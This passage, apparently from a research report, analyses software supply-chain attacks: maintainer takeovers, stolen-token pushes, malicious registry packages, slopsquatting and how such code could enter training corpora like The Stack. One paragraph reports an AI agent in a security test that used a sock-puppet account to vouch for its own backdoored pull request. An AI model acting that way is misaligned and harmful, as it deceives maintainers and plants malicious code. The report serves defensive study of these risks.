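These senders were easier to refuse than Jia Tan, who had contributed good patches for months before anyone asked Collin to share control. The senders' request also went to a council with security policies, whereas Collin was exhausted and working alone.

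| Project | Route to control | Time to detection | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | Useful patches, plus pressure on a tired maintainer | 33 days after the first backdoored release | Andres Freund, while investigating slow logins |
| event-stream | An offer to look after a neglected package | About 10 weeks to the first report | An outsider who noticed an outdated function |
| rpc-websocket | Takeover of an abandoned package | 1,216 days | Unknown |
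| Unnamed OpenJS project | Emails asking for maintainer rights | Refused before the senders gained any rights | The foundation's council |

Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs such as friendly but persistent requests for control, endorsements from other unknown people, and a false sense of urgency. The alert also recommends that a second developer review every change, if possible, even when it comes from a maintainer. That would have given someone a chance to question Jia Tan's test files. But a sole maintainer can't follow this advice without first finding someone to trust, and Collin was looking for help when he accepted Jia Tan's.

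More recent takeovers have needed less persuasion. Antipov (2026) reports in *Идеальный open-source* that attackers took over abandoned packages in a collection maintained by Arch Linux users, then released malicious updates. Arch's developers responded by disabling a popular feature.

An attacker can also try to buy a project. *Can You Trust an Acquired WordPress Plugin?* (2026) points out that a plugin, an add-on for the website software WordPress, can change owners while keeping its name and reviews, so website owners may not know that the developer they trusted has left.

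AI may make it easier for attackers to create fake supporters. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a UK government security test used a second account to vouch for its own malicious pull request, which the maintainer refused.

### How many projects are exposed

Many projects depend on one person. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam write that small teams or single developers maintain many JavaScript projects, and that the companies relying on them contribute very little, but they don't give a number. The best available figure may be that 43% of research software repositories had a single contributor, though this probably includes many small projects that nobody would bother to take over.

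The number of contributors is only a rough guide to the risk. A sole maintainer who enjoys the work has no reason to give it up, and a project that lists several people may have only one who is still active. Collin wasn't the only contributor to xz, but he was the only person who could say no, and he was struggling to keep up.

Counting projects separately can also hide how much depends on one developer. Tarr had created more than 450 packages and could hardly have maintained them all. An attacker who gained the trust of such a developer, or who bought or inherited their account, might get access to hundreds of packages at once. Ohm and colleagues cite an earlier study of npm that identified very active developers and very popular packages as single points of failure.

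An abandoned package may have nobody who can refuse or correct a change. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists finding someone who can publish a fix among the jobs still left to a package's users. If users can't find that person when a scanner reports an ordinary vulnerability, they will have the same difficulty when the code is malicious.

An attacker can sometimes gain the right to publish a package without contacting anyone. npm lets maintainers authorise a particular GitHub repository to publish a package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that for more than 1,500 packages, anyone who claimed the name of an abandoned GitHub repository could have gained the right to publish new versions. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. The figure counts packages that were open to takeover and doesn't measure how many of them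 attackers took over.

### What a few known cases can show

Researchers can study only the takeovers that have been discovered. If each successful takeover has a probability *d* of having been discovered by now, three known cases suggest a total of about 3/*d*, which is four if *d* is 0.75 and 60 if it is 0.05. Researchers can't tell from the three cases which value is closer, because the cases contain no information about undiscovered takeovers.

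The way people found these two attacks is a reason to suspect that *d* is well below one. Freund noticed slow logins, and at event-stream an outsider noticed an outdated function. No maintainer of either project found the malware by reviewing the code. Both attacks could have lasted much longer if the attackers had programmed more carefully.

These cases may also be a poor guide to the risks for a training corpus. Both attackers published code that did something harmful when it ran, which gave other people a chance to notice it. Planted vulnerabilities and poison aimed at models offer fewer such clues, so a count of discovered takeovers is least informative about the attacks that would matter most to a corpus builder.

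There is also some evidence that takeovers of prominent projects are rare. After the xz attack, maintainers had good reason to look again at anyone who had recently asked for control. The OpenJS and OpenSSF alert reported one refused attempt and two suspicious patterns, but no completed takeovers. This is weak evidence, because the people best placed to report a successful takeover may not know it happened. The work involved also suggests they are rare, since few attackers would spend two years helping a compression project just to get text into a training corpus.

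The known detection times are probably also too short, because they exclude attacks that nobody has found yet. Attackers can still stay hidden for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes malicious packages, apparently not takeovers, that attackers had been publishing on npm since August 2023. If malicious code from a January 2025 takeover stayed hidden for as long as the code in rpc-websocket, nobody would report it until May 2028.

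## Malicious commits pushed through stolen accounts

An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials doesn't need to spend years contributing useful patches, as Jia Tan did. Suppose Ben is one of three maintainers of the spreadsheet library that Ana wanted to improve. His laptop stores an access token so that he doesn't have to type a password every time he pushes code. GitHub accepts any push with a valid token from an account that has permission to change the repository. If malware copies the token from Ben's laptop, the attacker can push a commit straight to the default branch, without opening a pull request that the other two maintainers could refuse.

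Even if the three maintainers have agreed to review one another's work, a thief has no reason to comply. Review protects the library only if they have set GitHub to reject unreviewed changes from everyone, including Ben.

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only Ben's password but not one who has his token, because a token works without a new login.

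Branch protection rules limit what people can do to a branch. Maintainers can use them to block force-pushes, which overwrite a repository's recorded history, but someone using a stolen account can still add an ordinary commit on top of the existing history. Maintainers can also require a second person to approve every change. This stops a thief who controls only one maintainer's account, unless that maintainer is an administrator who can turn the rule off.

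### Two intrusions that developers caught quickly

In 2003 Linux developers kept the kernel's official history in a system called BitKeeper. A separate server offered a copy in an older format, CVS, for people who preferred it. Someone broke into that server and edited the copy directly, adding a change that would have let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. On 5 November 2003 Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, reported that a routine comparison had found a mismatch between the copy and the original. The change had been there for about a day. It couldn't have spread to the official version, because updates went only from BitKeeper to the copy.

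On 28 March 2021 someone pushed two malicious commits to the official repository of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The repository was on the project's own server. One commit was under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and the other under that of Nikita Popov, a leading maintainer. The code would have let the attacker run commands on websites that installed the altered version. Developers who routinely read new commits noticed the first within hours and reversed it. The second commit restored the code, and they removed it again before any release included it.

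Popov first suspected that the attacker had broken into the server, but in April he wrote that the project's user database might have leaked. PHP moved its official repository to GitHub and required contributors to use two-factor login. This was a sensible response to stolen passwords, though it would have given less protection against stolen tokens.

Both projects caught the malicious change after it had arrived, and both relied on something small projects often lack. Linux had a second copy of its code to compare against, and PHP had people who read each other's commits without being asked.

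### Force-pushes at Plone

Plone is a long-running program for managing websites, and some people who had not contributed for years could still change its code. On 7 January 2026 an attacker used one of their accounts to force-push malicious code to five Plone repositories. According to van Rees (2026), in *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes*, the attacker had used the former contributor's logged-in session to create a new token, then waited two months before using it.

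GitHub adds a note to an open pull request when somebody force-pushes to its branch. Plone's developers saw some of these notes, looked at the code and found what they took to be malware. At first they missed a push that had changed the default branch of the plone.app.mosaic repository, where there was probably no pull request to display a note. The malicious commit carried the date 18 December, but GitHub's list of branches showed a different date for the last update, and the last person to edit the branch was the owner of the stolen account.

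The developers had removed that code by 31 January, at most 24 days after the attack. A corpus builder who copied the repository every two years would have had at most a 3.3% chance of collecting it.

Most Plone repositories already blocked force-pushes to the main branch, which may explain why only one attempt on a default branch succeeded. Afterwards van Rees extended the rule to the default and maintenance branches across the whole organisation. The rule wouldn't prevent a similar attack, since the attacker could have pushed an ordinary commit, but that commit would appear in the history as new, so people would be more likely to notice it.

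### Mass campaigns in 2026

The attack on Plone involved one account. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) reported that an attacker had used the same general method to alter more than 240 Python repositories between 8 and 13 March. Sharma's colleagues at StepSecurity, a security company, were the first to find the altered repositories. The attacker had stolen tokens from developers who installed malicious add-ons for their code editors, then replaced the newest commit on the default branch of their repositories with an altered version.

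The victims included small web applications and machine-learning research code, and one of the better-known repositories had 70 stars. Another security company, Aikido, found at least 151 more affected repositories in a wave from 3 to 9 March. Sharma links that wave to the same attacker. Sharma wrote that no other documented campaign had used this method of force-pushing, but the Plone attack, disclosed six weeks earlier, looks very similar.

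PolinRider, the North Korean campaign that also sent pull requests to famous projects, spread much further through its victims' accounts. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Caused Dozens of npm, Go, PHP Compromises* (2026) explains that once the malware is on a developer's computer, it can push commits from there with the developer's stored credentials. Nobody logs in from an unfamiliar device, so two-factor login and new-device warnings don't help.

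OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 675 infected repositories belonging to 352 owners by 8 March. The total rose to 1,951 repositories by 11 April and 4,367 by 9 July. OpenSourceMalware found them by searching public code for text that the malware leaves behind.

The number of known infections almost tripled between March and April, but part of the increase came from better searching. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026) describes how the researchers got around a limit of 1,000 results per search and found another 157 infected repositories by including forks. The actual number of infections therefore may not have grown as much.

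The researchers also checked 36 of the new repositories at random and found malware in all of them. This is good evidence that most of the list is correct, though a sample of 36 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 8%. At least 34 repositories on the list belonged to job-seekers whose accounts had not been stolen. They had completed a fake coding test and published their work, not knowing that the test installed malware. Because they pushed the code willingly, a rule against unauthorised pushes would have made no difference.

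Individuals owned 2,260 (93.5%) of the 2,417 repositories that the July search added. Most of these repositories probably had no second maintainer who could have approved changes.

The figure of over 7,600 in The Hacker News' headline *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (2026) comes from different researchers. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) attributes it to the security company Apiiro, which counted 7,609 repositories in 2,330 accounts. This works out to 3.3 repositories per account, compared with 2.0 per owner in OpenSourceMalware's July total. Attackers may have altered more of each victim's repositories by November, or the two groups may have searched differently, so the rise from 4,367 to 7,609 isn't a reliable measure of growth.

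The campaign was still active, though. According to ThreatRoundup, Apiiro found that attackers hit 2,040 repositories between 27 October and 6 November. SafeDep, another security company, found a new version of the malware in 375 repositories that month. The Hacker News also mentions evidence that the campaign may have begun in February 2025, in which case it ran for about a year before anyone counted its victims.

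These infections matter for training corpora because crawlers usually copy a repository's default branch. GitHub's code search covers only default branches, so the repositories that researchers found through it had the malware there. In 94% of the repositories from July, the malware was in configuration files, which are ordinary text.

In a faster campaign called Megalodon, attackers pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours on 18 May 2026. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* (2026) takes these figures from SafeDep, which discovered the campaign. The commits altered the files that control projects' automated checks so that the checks would steal credentials.

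SafeDep found the campaign through Tiledesk, an open-source chat program with malicious versions on npm. The maintainer, who had the right to refuse the malicious code, unknowingly published it from the altered repository between 19 and 21 May. The attacker never accessed Tiledesk's npm account.

StepSecurity (2026) blames weak branch protection for the campaign's success. The attackers could push directly to default branches without approval. If the projects had required review, the attackers would have needed to persuade a maintainer of each one to merge a pull request, which would have been hard to do thousands of times in an afternoon. Neither report explains how the attackers got permission to change so many repositories.

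More campaigns followed in the autumn. The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026) reports that attackers planted over 13,500 branches across 850 stolen accounts. A crawler that copies only default branches would probably miss these branches. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) describes credential-stealing code that ran in at least 1,806 repositories. Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* may describe the same campaign, in which case the attacker pushed the code to far more repositories than those where it is known to have run.

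*How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) reports the largest count that researchers have explained in detail, though that count doesn't depend on stolen accounts. Orchid found a copy of one of Orchid's projects under someone else's account. The copy kept all the original commits and listed Orchid as a contributor, but its readme file, the project's introductory page, had a new link. The link led to an archive containing a trojan, a harmful program that poses as a useful one. Orchid then wrote a script to look for repositories with the same pattern of updates and found about 10,000.

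Orchid could not refuse the change. A crawler would mostly have collected a second copy of the original project's harmless code, along with a link to the trojan. The count also relies on pattern matching. Orchid states that every repository contains a trojan, but doesn't describe testing all 10,000 archives.

Researchers have published much less about removal than about infection:

| Campaign | Repositories | First-hand source of the count | What is known about removal |
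|---|---|---|---|
| ForceMemo | More than 240 | Sharma | The first owners restored their code on 14 March, six days after the attacks began |
| PolinRider, to July | 4,367 | OpenSourceMalware | No total, but eight of the 13 accounts behind one group of 16 infected packages have gone |
| PolinRider, to November | 7,609 | Apiiro | Unknown |
| Megalodon | 5,561 | SafeDep | Unknown |
| Copies with trojan links | About 10,000 | Orchid | GitHub removed two, about six weeks after Orchid reported them |

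OpenSourceMalware's July search found only two repositories from its April list. Owners may have cleaned up nearly all the others, or the researchers may have designed the search to find new victims. Removing a repository doesn't always remove the code. The 16 infected packages in the table were for the programming language Go, whose download server keeps permanent copies. OpenSourceMalware reports that people could still download the packages after the accounts had disappeared.

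### Two-step approval at LiteLLM

Requiring a second person's approval should make a stolen account much less useful. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any one maintainer's credentials (an invented figure). The thief then has a 9.6% chance of stealing at least one set in a year, but only a 0.4% chance of stealing at least two, if the thefts are independent. They weren't in October 2026, when an attacker got three sets from one company because the first theft led to the others.

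LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets developers use many AI models through one interface. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company that makes LiteLLM accidentally published a commit containing the master key to an internal system. Staff noticed quickly and force-pushed over the commit, but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the system and take a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub had issued the token after a two-factor login, so the attacker didn't have to pass that check.

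The attacker then used the owner's access to run code that collected other credentials, including tokens from two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, also found that credential-stealing code had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the malicious release. Someone who noticed it then could have prevented the release.

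LiteLLM required approval at two points. The first was for changes to the repository that controls releases. The attacker wanted to make that repository fetch the package from a malicious one, but couldn't get the change approved because very few people were allowed to approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and pushed the change.

The second was for the release itself. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office approves it. Earlier that week, staff had relaxed the rule so that any other engineer could approve it, because they wanted to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

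The stricter rule might not have stopped the attacker, who Wang acknowledges could have used the owner's token to remove it. Wang suspects that the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to avoid suspicious log entries. The approval rule for the release repository did stop the attacker until they used the owner's token to override it. Two-step approval is still worth having, but it depends on protecting the accounts that can turn it off.

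The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and it was unavailable by 13:23. Copies on another service stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access to it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate from Wiz that people downloaded the package about 49,000 times in that time. A crawler copying LiteLLM's main repository would probably have missed the malware, since the release came from a different repository.

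### Why commit dates are weak evidence

Each commit carries two dates. The author date is supposed to show when someone first wrote the change, and the committer date when someone recorded it in its present form. Git, the program that most developers use to record commits, takes both dates from the developer's computer, so anyone who can push to a repository can set them to whatever they like.

The ForceMemo attacker gave malicious commits the author dates of the commits they replaced. In the request_validator repository, the malicious commit's author date was April 2017. But the attacker left the real committer date, 10 March 2026, so anyone who compared the two could see the mismatch.

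Developers also rewrite history for good reasons, so a gap like this doesn't prove there was an attack. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, a study of 111 million repositories in the Software Heritage archive, gives reordering commits and removing data from them as examples. LiteLLM's staff were trying to remove data when they overwrote the commit that contained the master key.

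The PolinRider attackers changed the committer date as well, so the two dates could match and both be false. OpenSourceMalware compared the dates given for 64 infected Go packages with GH Archive, a public record of when developers pushed code to GitHub. It judged 43 dates forged and five genuine, and had too little information to judge the other 16. One commit was dated December 2024 but was pushed on 8 June 2026. The attacker had added it as an ordinary commit, so blocking force-pushes wouldn't have stopped it.

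This test can wrongly flag a genuine date as forged, since a developer may record a commit on one day and push it on another. OpenSourceMalware replies that ordinary delays wouldn't produce such a clear pattern. All five genuine dates fell within seven weeks in May and June 2026, while all 42 of the dates from 2018 to 2025 that OpenSourceMalware could check appeared to be forged. These packages were already known to be malicious, so the results can't be used to estimate how common false dates are across GitHub.

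Keeping only code dated before 2025 would not exclude all the attacks of 2026, because the filter would let in the commit backdated to December 2024 and any others backdated far enough. Push records are better evidence, because GitHub's servers create them and a thief with a maintainer's token can't edit them. An older snapshot of the repository can also help. If a copy of the default branch from early 2025 doesn't contain a commit dated 2024, somebody probably added it later.

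## Lookalike and malicious packages in registries

If a thief uses Ben's token, the project's two other maintainers may notice. An attacker can avoid them by publishing a new package instead. Suppose Ben's spreadsheet library is on PyPI as tidysheets. The attacker opens a PyPI account and uploads a package under the unused name tidysheet. Anyone who leaves off the last letter when installing Ben's library gets the attacker's code.

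Nobody asks Ben's permission, because tidysheet is formally a separate project and the attacker is its maintainer. Ben can report the package if he hears about it, but only the attacker or PyPI's operators can take it down.

### What registry operators check

In August 2019, PyPI, npm and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) had no automated or manual review of new packages. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) found that the operators relied on users to find and report malware. npm and RubyGems had some protection against names too close to existing ones, and PyPI had none.

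PyPI's operators started a pilot of automatic scanning in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). They have also temporarily stopped accepting new users and projects during waves of attacks.

npm still had no compulsory scan before publication in 2026, according to Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*. They found that 80.3% of the malicious packages they studied used no technique for evading detection, and argue that attackers don't bother because nothing checks their packages first. npm has tightened its security in other ways. But SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reports that a malicious release in July 2026 got past the new measures.

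Reporting a package doesn't guarantee its removal. Duan's team scanned more than a million packages and reported 339 previously unreported ones that they judged malicious. Registry operators confirmed and removed 278 of them, including all seven on PyPI and 252 of 291 on RubyGems, but only 19 of 41 on npm. Decisions were difficult partly because the registries had no clear rule for separating theft of information from ordinary user tracking. For example, npm's staff were still investigating a package with over 100,000 downloads that sent details of the user's system to its developer.

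### Lookalike names

In 2016 a researcher named Tschacher used misspelt package names in a proof-of-concept attack on package registries. Attackers have widely used the same idea. Of the 174 malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues studied, 61% imitated the name of an existing package.

Ohm and colleagues found that the fake names differed from the real ones by a mean of 2.3 single-character changes and a median of one. A rule against names one character away from an existing package might have stopped around half of them, though it would also have turned away honest developers whose package names happened to be similar. It would have missed pythonkafka, which reverses the two halves of kafka-python and is 11 changes away.

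The 61% figure covers only known malicious packages, so it may overstate the share of all malicious packages that are lookalikes. Researchers can find lookalikes by comparing lists of names, but malicious packages with original names are harder to find.

A small difference in a package's name can fool many people. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a package called request, one letter short of the popular requests, had 6,061,233 downloads before anyone identified it as malicious. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems, which may download the same package every time they test a program.

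A more recent study by Neupane and colleagues, cited in the 2026 npm comparison, sorted 1,232 documented attacks into 13 kinds of name confusion, including typosquatting. In a related method, dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's private one, and the company's computers may fetch the wrong one. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described 33 npm packages of this kind, from three accounts that it attributed to one operator. The packages were taken down after Microsoft contacted npm. No open-source maintainer could have noticed the imitation, because the original packages were not public.

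### Names that code models invent

An AI model that writes code may generate instructions to install a package with a made-up name. If an attacker has already registered that name, a programmer who follows the instructions installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

A package name invented by a model may not resemble the name of any real package, so a rule against near-misspellings doesn't help, and no maintainer has a reason to complain. The attacker does have to guess the name in advance, so the attack's success depends on how often models repeat a particular invented name, rather than how often they invent names in general. If a model gives a million programmers a different invented name each, registering one of those names gains the attacker at most one victim, but if it gives 1,000 of them the same name, the attacker may gain hundreds.

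OpenSourceMalware used the term for an npm campaign it found in August 2026. One package, checkout-mobile-bnpl, posed as a toolkit for mobile apps. A model could plausibly have made up that name, but so could a person, so the name alone is weak evidence that the attacker got it from a model.

### How long malicious packages stay up

Ohm and colleagues found that malicious packages were first publicly reported a mean of 209 days, and a median of 67 days, after publication. Removal can come later than the report, but an imitation of the jellyfish package was removed from PyPI the same day it was reported. It had been uploaded in December 2018 and stayed up for a year and a day. It was reported only after a second package that depended on it appeared.

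The mean time a package stays up is more informative than the median for someone who copies a registry at a random moment. A package that stays up for 400 days is 40 times as likely to be in the copy as one that stays up for ten, and such long-lived packages raise the mean.

The same effect probably makes the best-known figure from Duan and colleagues too high for malicious packages in general. They found that 20% of 651 malicious packages lasted over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. They discovered 339 of these packages themselves, and other people had already reported the other 312. A scan of everything in a registry mostly finds long-lived packages, because the short-lived ones have already gone.

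Guo, Xu and colleagues studied 861 malicious PyPI packages and found that 28% had been available for more than two months before discovery. In the earlier collection by Ohm and colleagues, about half had been available for at least 67 days. Discovery may have become faster. The choice of registry doesn't explain the difference, since PyPI had the longest average time in the earlier study. But packages published shortly before a study can be included only if someone found them quickly, which makes recent discovery times look shorter than they are.

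People also kept downloading the packages after they were discovered. For 72% of the 861 packages, more time passed between discovery and the last recorded download than between publication and discovery. In two cases, the last recorded download came about 1,500 days after discovery.

Cases from 2025 and 2026 range from less than two hours to more than a year:

| Package | How the attacker published it | Time available |
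|---|---|---|
| arrayref (Rust), August 2026 | Through a real maintainer's access | About 86 minutes |
| LiteLLM version 1.107.0 (PyPI), October 2026 | Through stolen credentials | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| axios (npm), March 2026 | As new versions of a popular package | Gone about 90 minutes after the first report |
| Ten lookalikes (npm), July 2025 | As new packages | Still up after about four months |
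| function-flag (npm), version of August 2025 | As part of the attacker's own package | Still up after 429 days |

Microsoft (2026) says the two malicious axios releases came out on 31 March. According to the security company R-fx Networks, they were first reported at around 02:00 UTC and removed at 03:29. The ten lookalike packages had been downloaded over 9,900 times in total when the technology news site ITPro reported that researchers had asked npm to remove them.

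The last row covers MALFEX, an npm campaign that began in August 2023. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) attributes 12 packages to one person, eight of them malicious. Three of the eight were still available on 7 October 2026, including function-flag, which accounted for 37,419 of the eight packages' 40,767 downloads. It first appeared in July 2024, so the package as a whole had been up for more than two years. The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) links another package to the campaign.

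Removal seems to have become very fast for popular packages. The malicious version of event-stream lasted 78 days in 2018, while those of axios and LiteLLM were gone within hours of discovery. Many people watch widely used packages, and Duan and colleagues had already found that malware tended to be removed from them sooner. There is no sign of a similar improvement for obscure packages in the lookalikes or MALFEX. But a few cases that made the news can't establish a new median, and an obscure package that npm removed within an hour probably wouldn't have made the news.

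### What continuous screening finds

A registry can look for malicious packages itself instead of waiting for reports. Montaruli and colleagues tested a detector on all packages published on PyPI from 31 March to 6 May 2025, except those without source code. This came to 91,949 releases of 38,567 packages.

Without running the code, the detector counts features such as calls to sensitive functions, web addresses and signs of disguised text, then gives each release a score. The operator sets the threshold score for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless releases.

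At the setting that the researchers chose for PyPI, the detector caught 92 malicious releases, or 2.48 a day, and raised 81 false alarms. It missed more than half of the 216 malicious releases, or 5.8 a day, that the researchers knew of. The true total is at least 216, because the researchers identified malicious releases from two public databases and by checking the detector's alarms, and they counted anything that both methods missed as harmless.

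The table compares settings. The last column assumes that someone spends one minute on each alarm, true or false.

| Limit on harmless releases flagged | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms | Checking time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 21 minutes |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 33 minutes |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 29 hours |

In interviews for an earlier study, PyPI's maintainers said they could spare about 20 minutes a week. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the 0.1% setting fits within that time, because the false alarms would take about 15 minutes. But maintainers have to check every alarm to learn which are false, so 33 minutes is a fairer estimate. With three hours a week, which one part-time reviewer could provide, PyPI could have caught nearly twice as many malicious releases.

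Known malware made up about one in 430 of these releases. Duan and colleagues scanned the existing contents of three registries and found previously unreported malware in about one package in 3,900. The studies used different methods, but malware should in any case be a smaller share of a registry's contents than of its new releases, because operators remove the malicious packages they find while harmless ones accumulate.

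The software company Sonatype reported a far higher count of 512,847 new malicious packages in 2024, which Montaruli and colleagues cite. If the rate in their trial held all year, PyPI would have had about 2,100. Most of Sonatype's total presumably comes from npm, and the two groups may also define "malicious" differently.

### How accurate detectors are

Detectors usually do better in tests than in use. On a standard collection of PyPI packages, a version of Montaruli's detector caught 95% of the malware while flagging 1% of harmless packages. On 80 days of real releases in late 2024, a similar version caught 69% at the same setting. After training on those releases, it reached the 83% shown for the 1% setting in the later trial.

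Attackers can also adapt. When the researchers rewrote known malicious packages to look different but do the same thing, the detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Retraining on rewritten examples raised it to 87%, but only against the same kinds of rewriting.

The 2026 npm comparison tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. It reports each tool's recall, the share of malicious packages that the tool flags, and precision, the share of flagged packages that are malicious. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a tool needs both to be high to score well.

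IntelGuard, which uses a language model, had the best F1 score of any single tool, at 95.98%. GuardDog, which uses fixed rules, was close at 93.32%. The other tools varied widely, with precision from 50% to nearly 100% and recall from 44% to 99%. Combining tools raised the best F1 score to 97.02%, but adding a tool with many false alarms to a good one could make the results worse.

Malicious packages are hard to detect mainly because harmless ones use the same functions. A build tool and a backdoor can start another program with lines of code that look identical. IntelGuard gives a model descriptions of known malware, and the model checks whether the code fits the package's stated purpose. Another tool, SocketAI, gives the same model only the code, and its recall was 49 percentage points lower.

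Tools that learn from past malware also went out of date. One tool's score fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that attackers had started writing simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages, so the drop didn't require more sophisticated disguises.

GuardDog's measured performance depends heavily on the test. In Montaruli's evaluation, it caught only 6.6% of malicious PyPI packages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The studies covered different registries and configured the tool differently. The npm test may also have favoured GuardDog, because experts decided which packages were malicious by looking at the places in the code that GuardDog and a second tool had flagged. They may therefore have discarded malware that neither tool could locate.

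The mix of packages matters even more. Almost half of the packages in the npm test were malicious, compared with about 0.2% of releases in the PyPI trial. A tool with 96% precision and 96% recall in the npm test would have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless packages. With the same recall and false-alarm rate in the PyPI trial, it would have caught 207 of the 216 malicious releases but raised more than 3,200 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would have been real. Actual performance would probably be somewhat better, because the harmless packages in the npm test were popular ones, which tend to cause more false alarms.

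### From a registry to a training corpus

Malware from a registry can reach even a crawler that visits only GitHub.

An attacker may keep a package's source in a public repository, perhaps to make the package look respectable. The Hacker News quotes the security company CloudSEK as saying that the person behind MALFEX had a GitHub account and repositories. But the repository may not contain the malicious code, as with flatmap-stream, the package that infected event-stream. None of these studies counted how many malicious packages had matching code on GitHub. Counting them afterwards would be hard because, as Ohm and colleagues found, the source is often gone by the time anyone investigates.

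Developers can also copy the malware into their own projects. Some save installed packages in their repositories so that their projects will work even if a registry is offline. If one of these packages is tidysheet, a crawler will find the attacker's code in an innocent person's repository, and the copy will remain after PyPI deletes the original. The studies here don't measure this route either.

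More often, a repository lists the packages it needs without including their code. If one of them is malicious, only its name enters the corpus, and a model could learn to recommend that name. On npm, this would do little harm after the package is removed, because npm replaces it with a placeholder.

Malicious packages can remain on mirrors after a registry deletes them. Mirrors are servers that hold a copy of a registry so that people nearby can download packages faster. Guo and colleagues looked for 2,035 malicious PyPI packages on 14 mirrors and found 1,661 of them (81.6%) on the one at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A mirror at Tencent had 66.9%, and one at Alibaba had only five packages. The mirrors probably differ because some mirroring software copies new packages from PyPI but doesn't pass on deletions.

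The 81.6% is probably too high for malicious packages in general, because the researchers had collected many of the packages from the Tsinghua mirror, and their sample couldn't include malware that had disappeared everywhere. Ohm and colleagues searched mirrors and archives for 469 known malicious packages and obtained 174, or 37%. The method still works on a large scale, though, and researchers used it for the 2026 comparison to recover 4,547 malicious npm versions from mirrors after npm had removed them.

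Security researchers also make copies of malicious packages. Ohm and colleagues share their collection only with people who can justify a request, but Guo, Xu and colleagues put theirs on GitHub, where a crawler could find it.

These packages would add fairly little text to a corpus. In the PyPI study, no package had more than 115 lines of malicious code, and many contained little else. Packages often downloaded the more complex part of an attack from another server only when they ran. The same collection also includes 2,355 malicious projects from GitHub. They contain about 10.7 million lines of Python, compared with 1.1 million in the PyPI packages, though both totals include some harmless code. A builder who copies only GitHub may therefore collect more malicious code from malware that people publish there directly than from lookalike packages.

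## How training corpora select and clean code

Once malicious code is on GitHub, the people who build a training corpus decide whether a model is trained on it. The best-documented corpus is The Stack, a series of public datasets of GitHub code. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first version in 2022 and the second in 2024. Hugging Face released the third in 2026.

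People who build training corpora copy nearly all public code, then use automatic rules to discard what they don't want. They don't ask maintainers which code is good. A maintainer's work affects which code is kept only where one of these rules happens to depend on it.

### From 224 million repositories to 4.9 trillion tokens

For The Stack v3, Hugging Face applied these rules:

| Step | What Hugging Face kept | Who affects the outcome |
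|---|---|---|
| Listing | Every GitHub repository in either of two public archives | Anyone who publishes a repository |
| Copying | The latest commit on the default branch, up to 7 August 2025 | Maintainers, who control that branch |
| Forks | Forks with at least five stars | GitHub users, who give the stars |
| File type | Text files of up to 5 MB in a language that software could identify | The file's author |
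| Licence | Files with a permissive licence or none | Maintainers, who choose the licence |
| Near-duplicates | One copy, from the repository with the most stars | GitHub users, who give the stars |
| Quality | Files that look like ordinary handwritten code | The file's author |
| Removal requests | Whatever owners hadn't asked to remove | Repository owners |

None of these rules depends on whether a second person reviewed the code.

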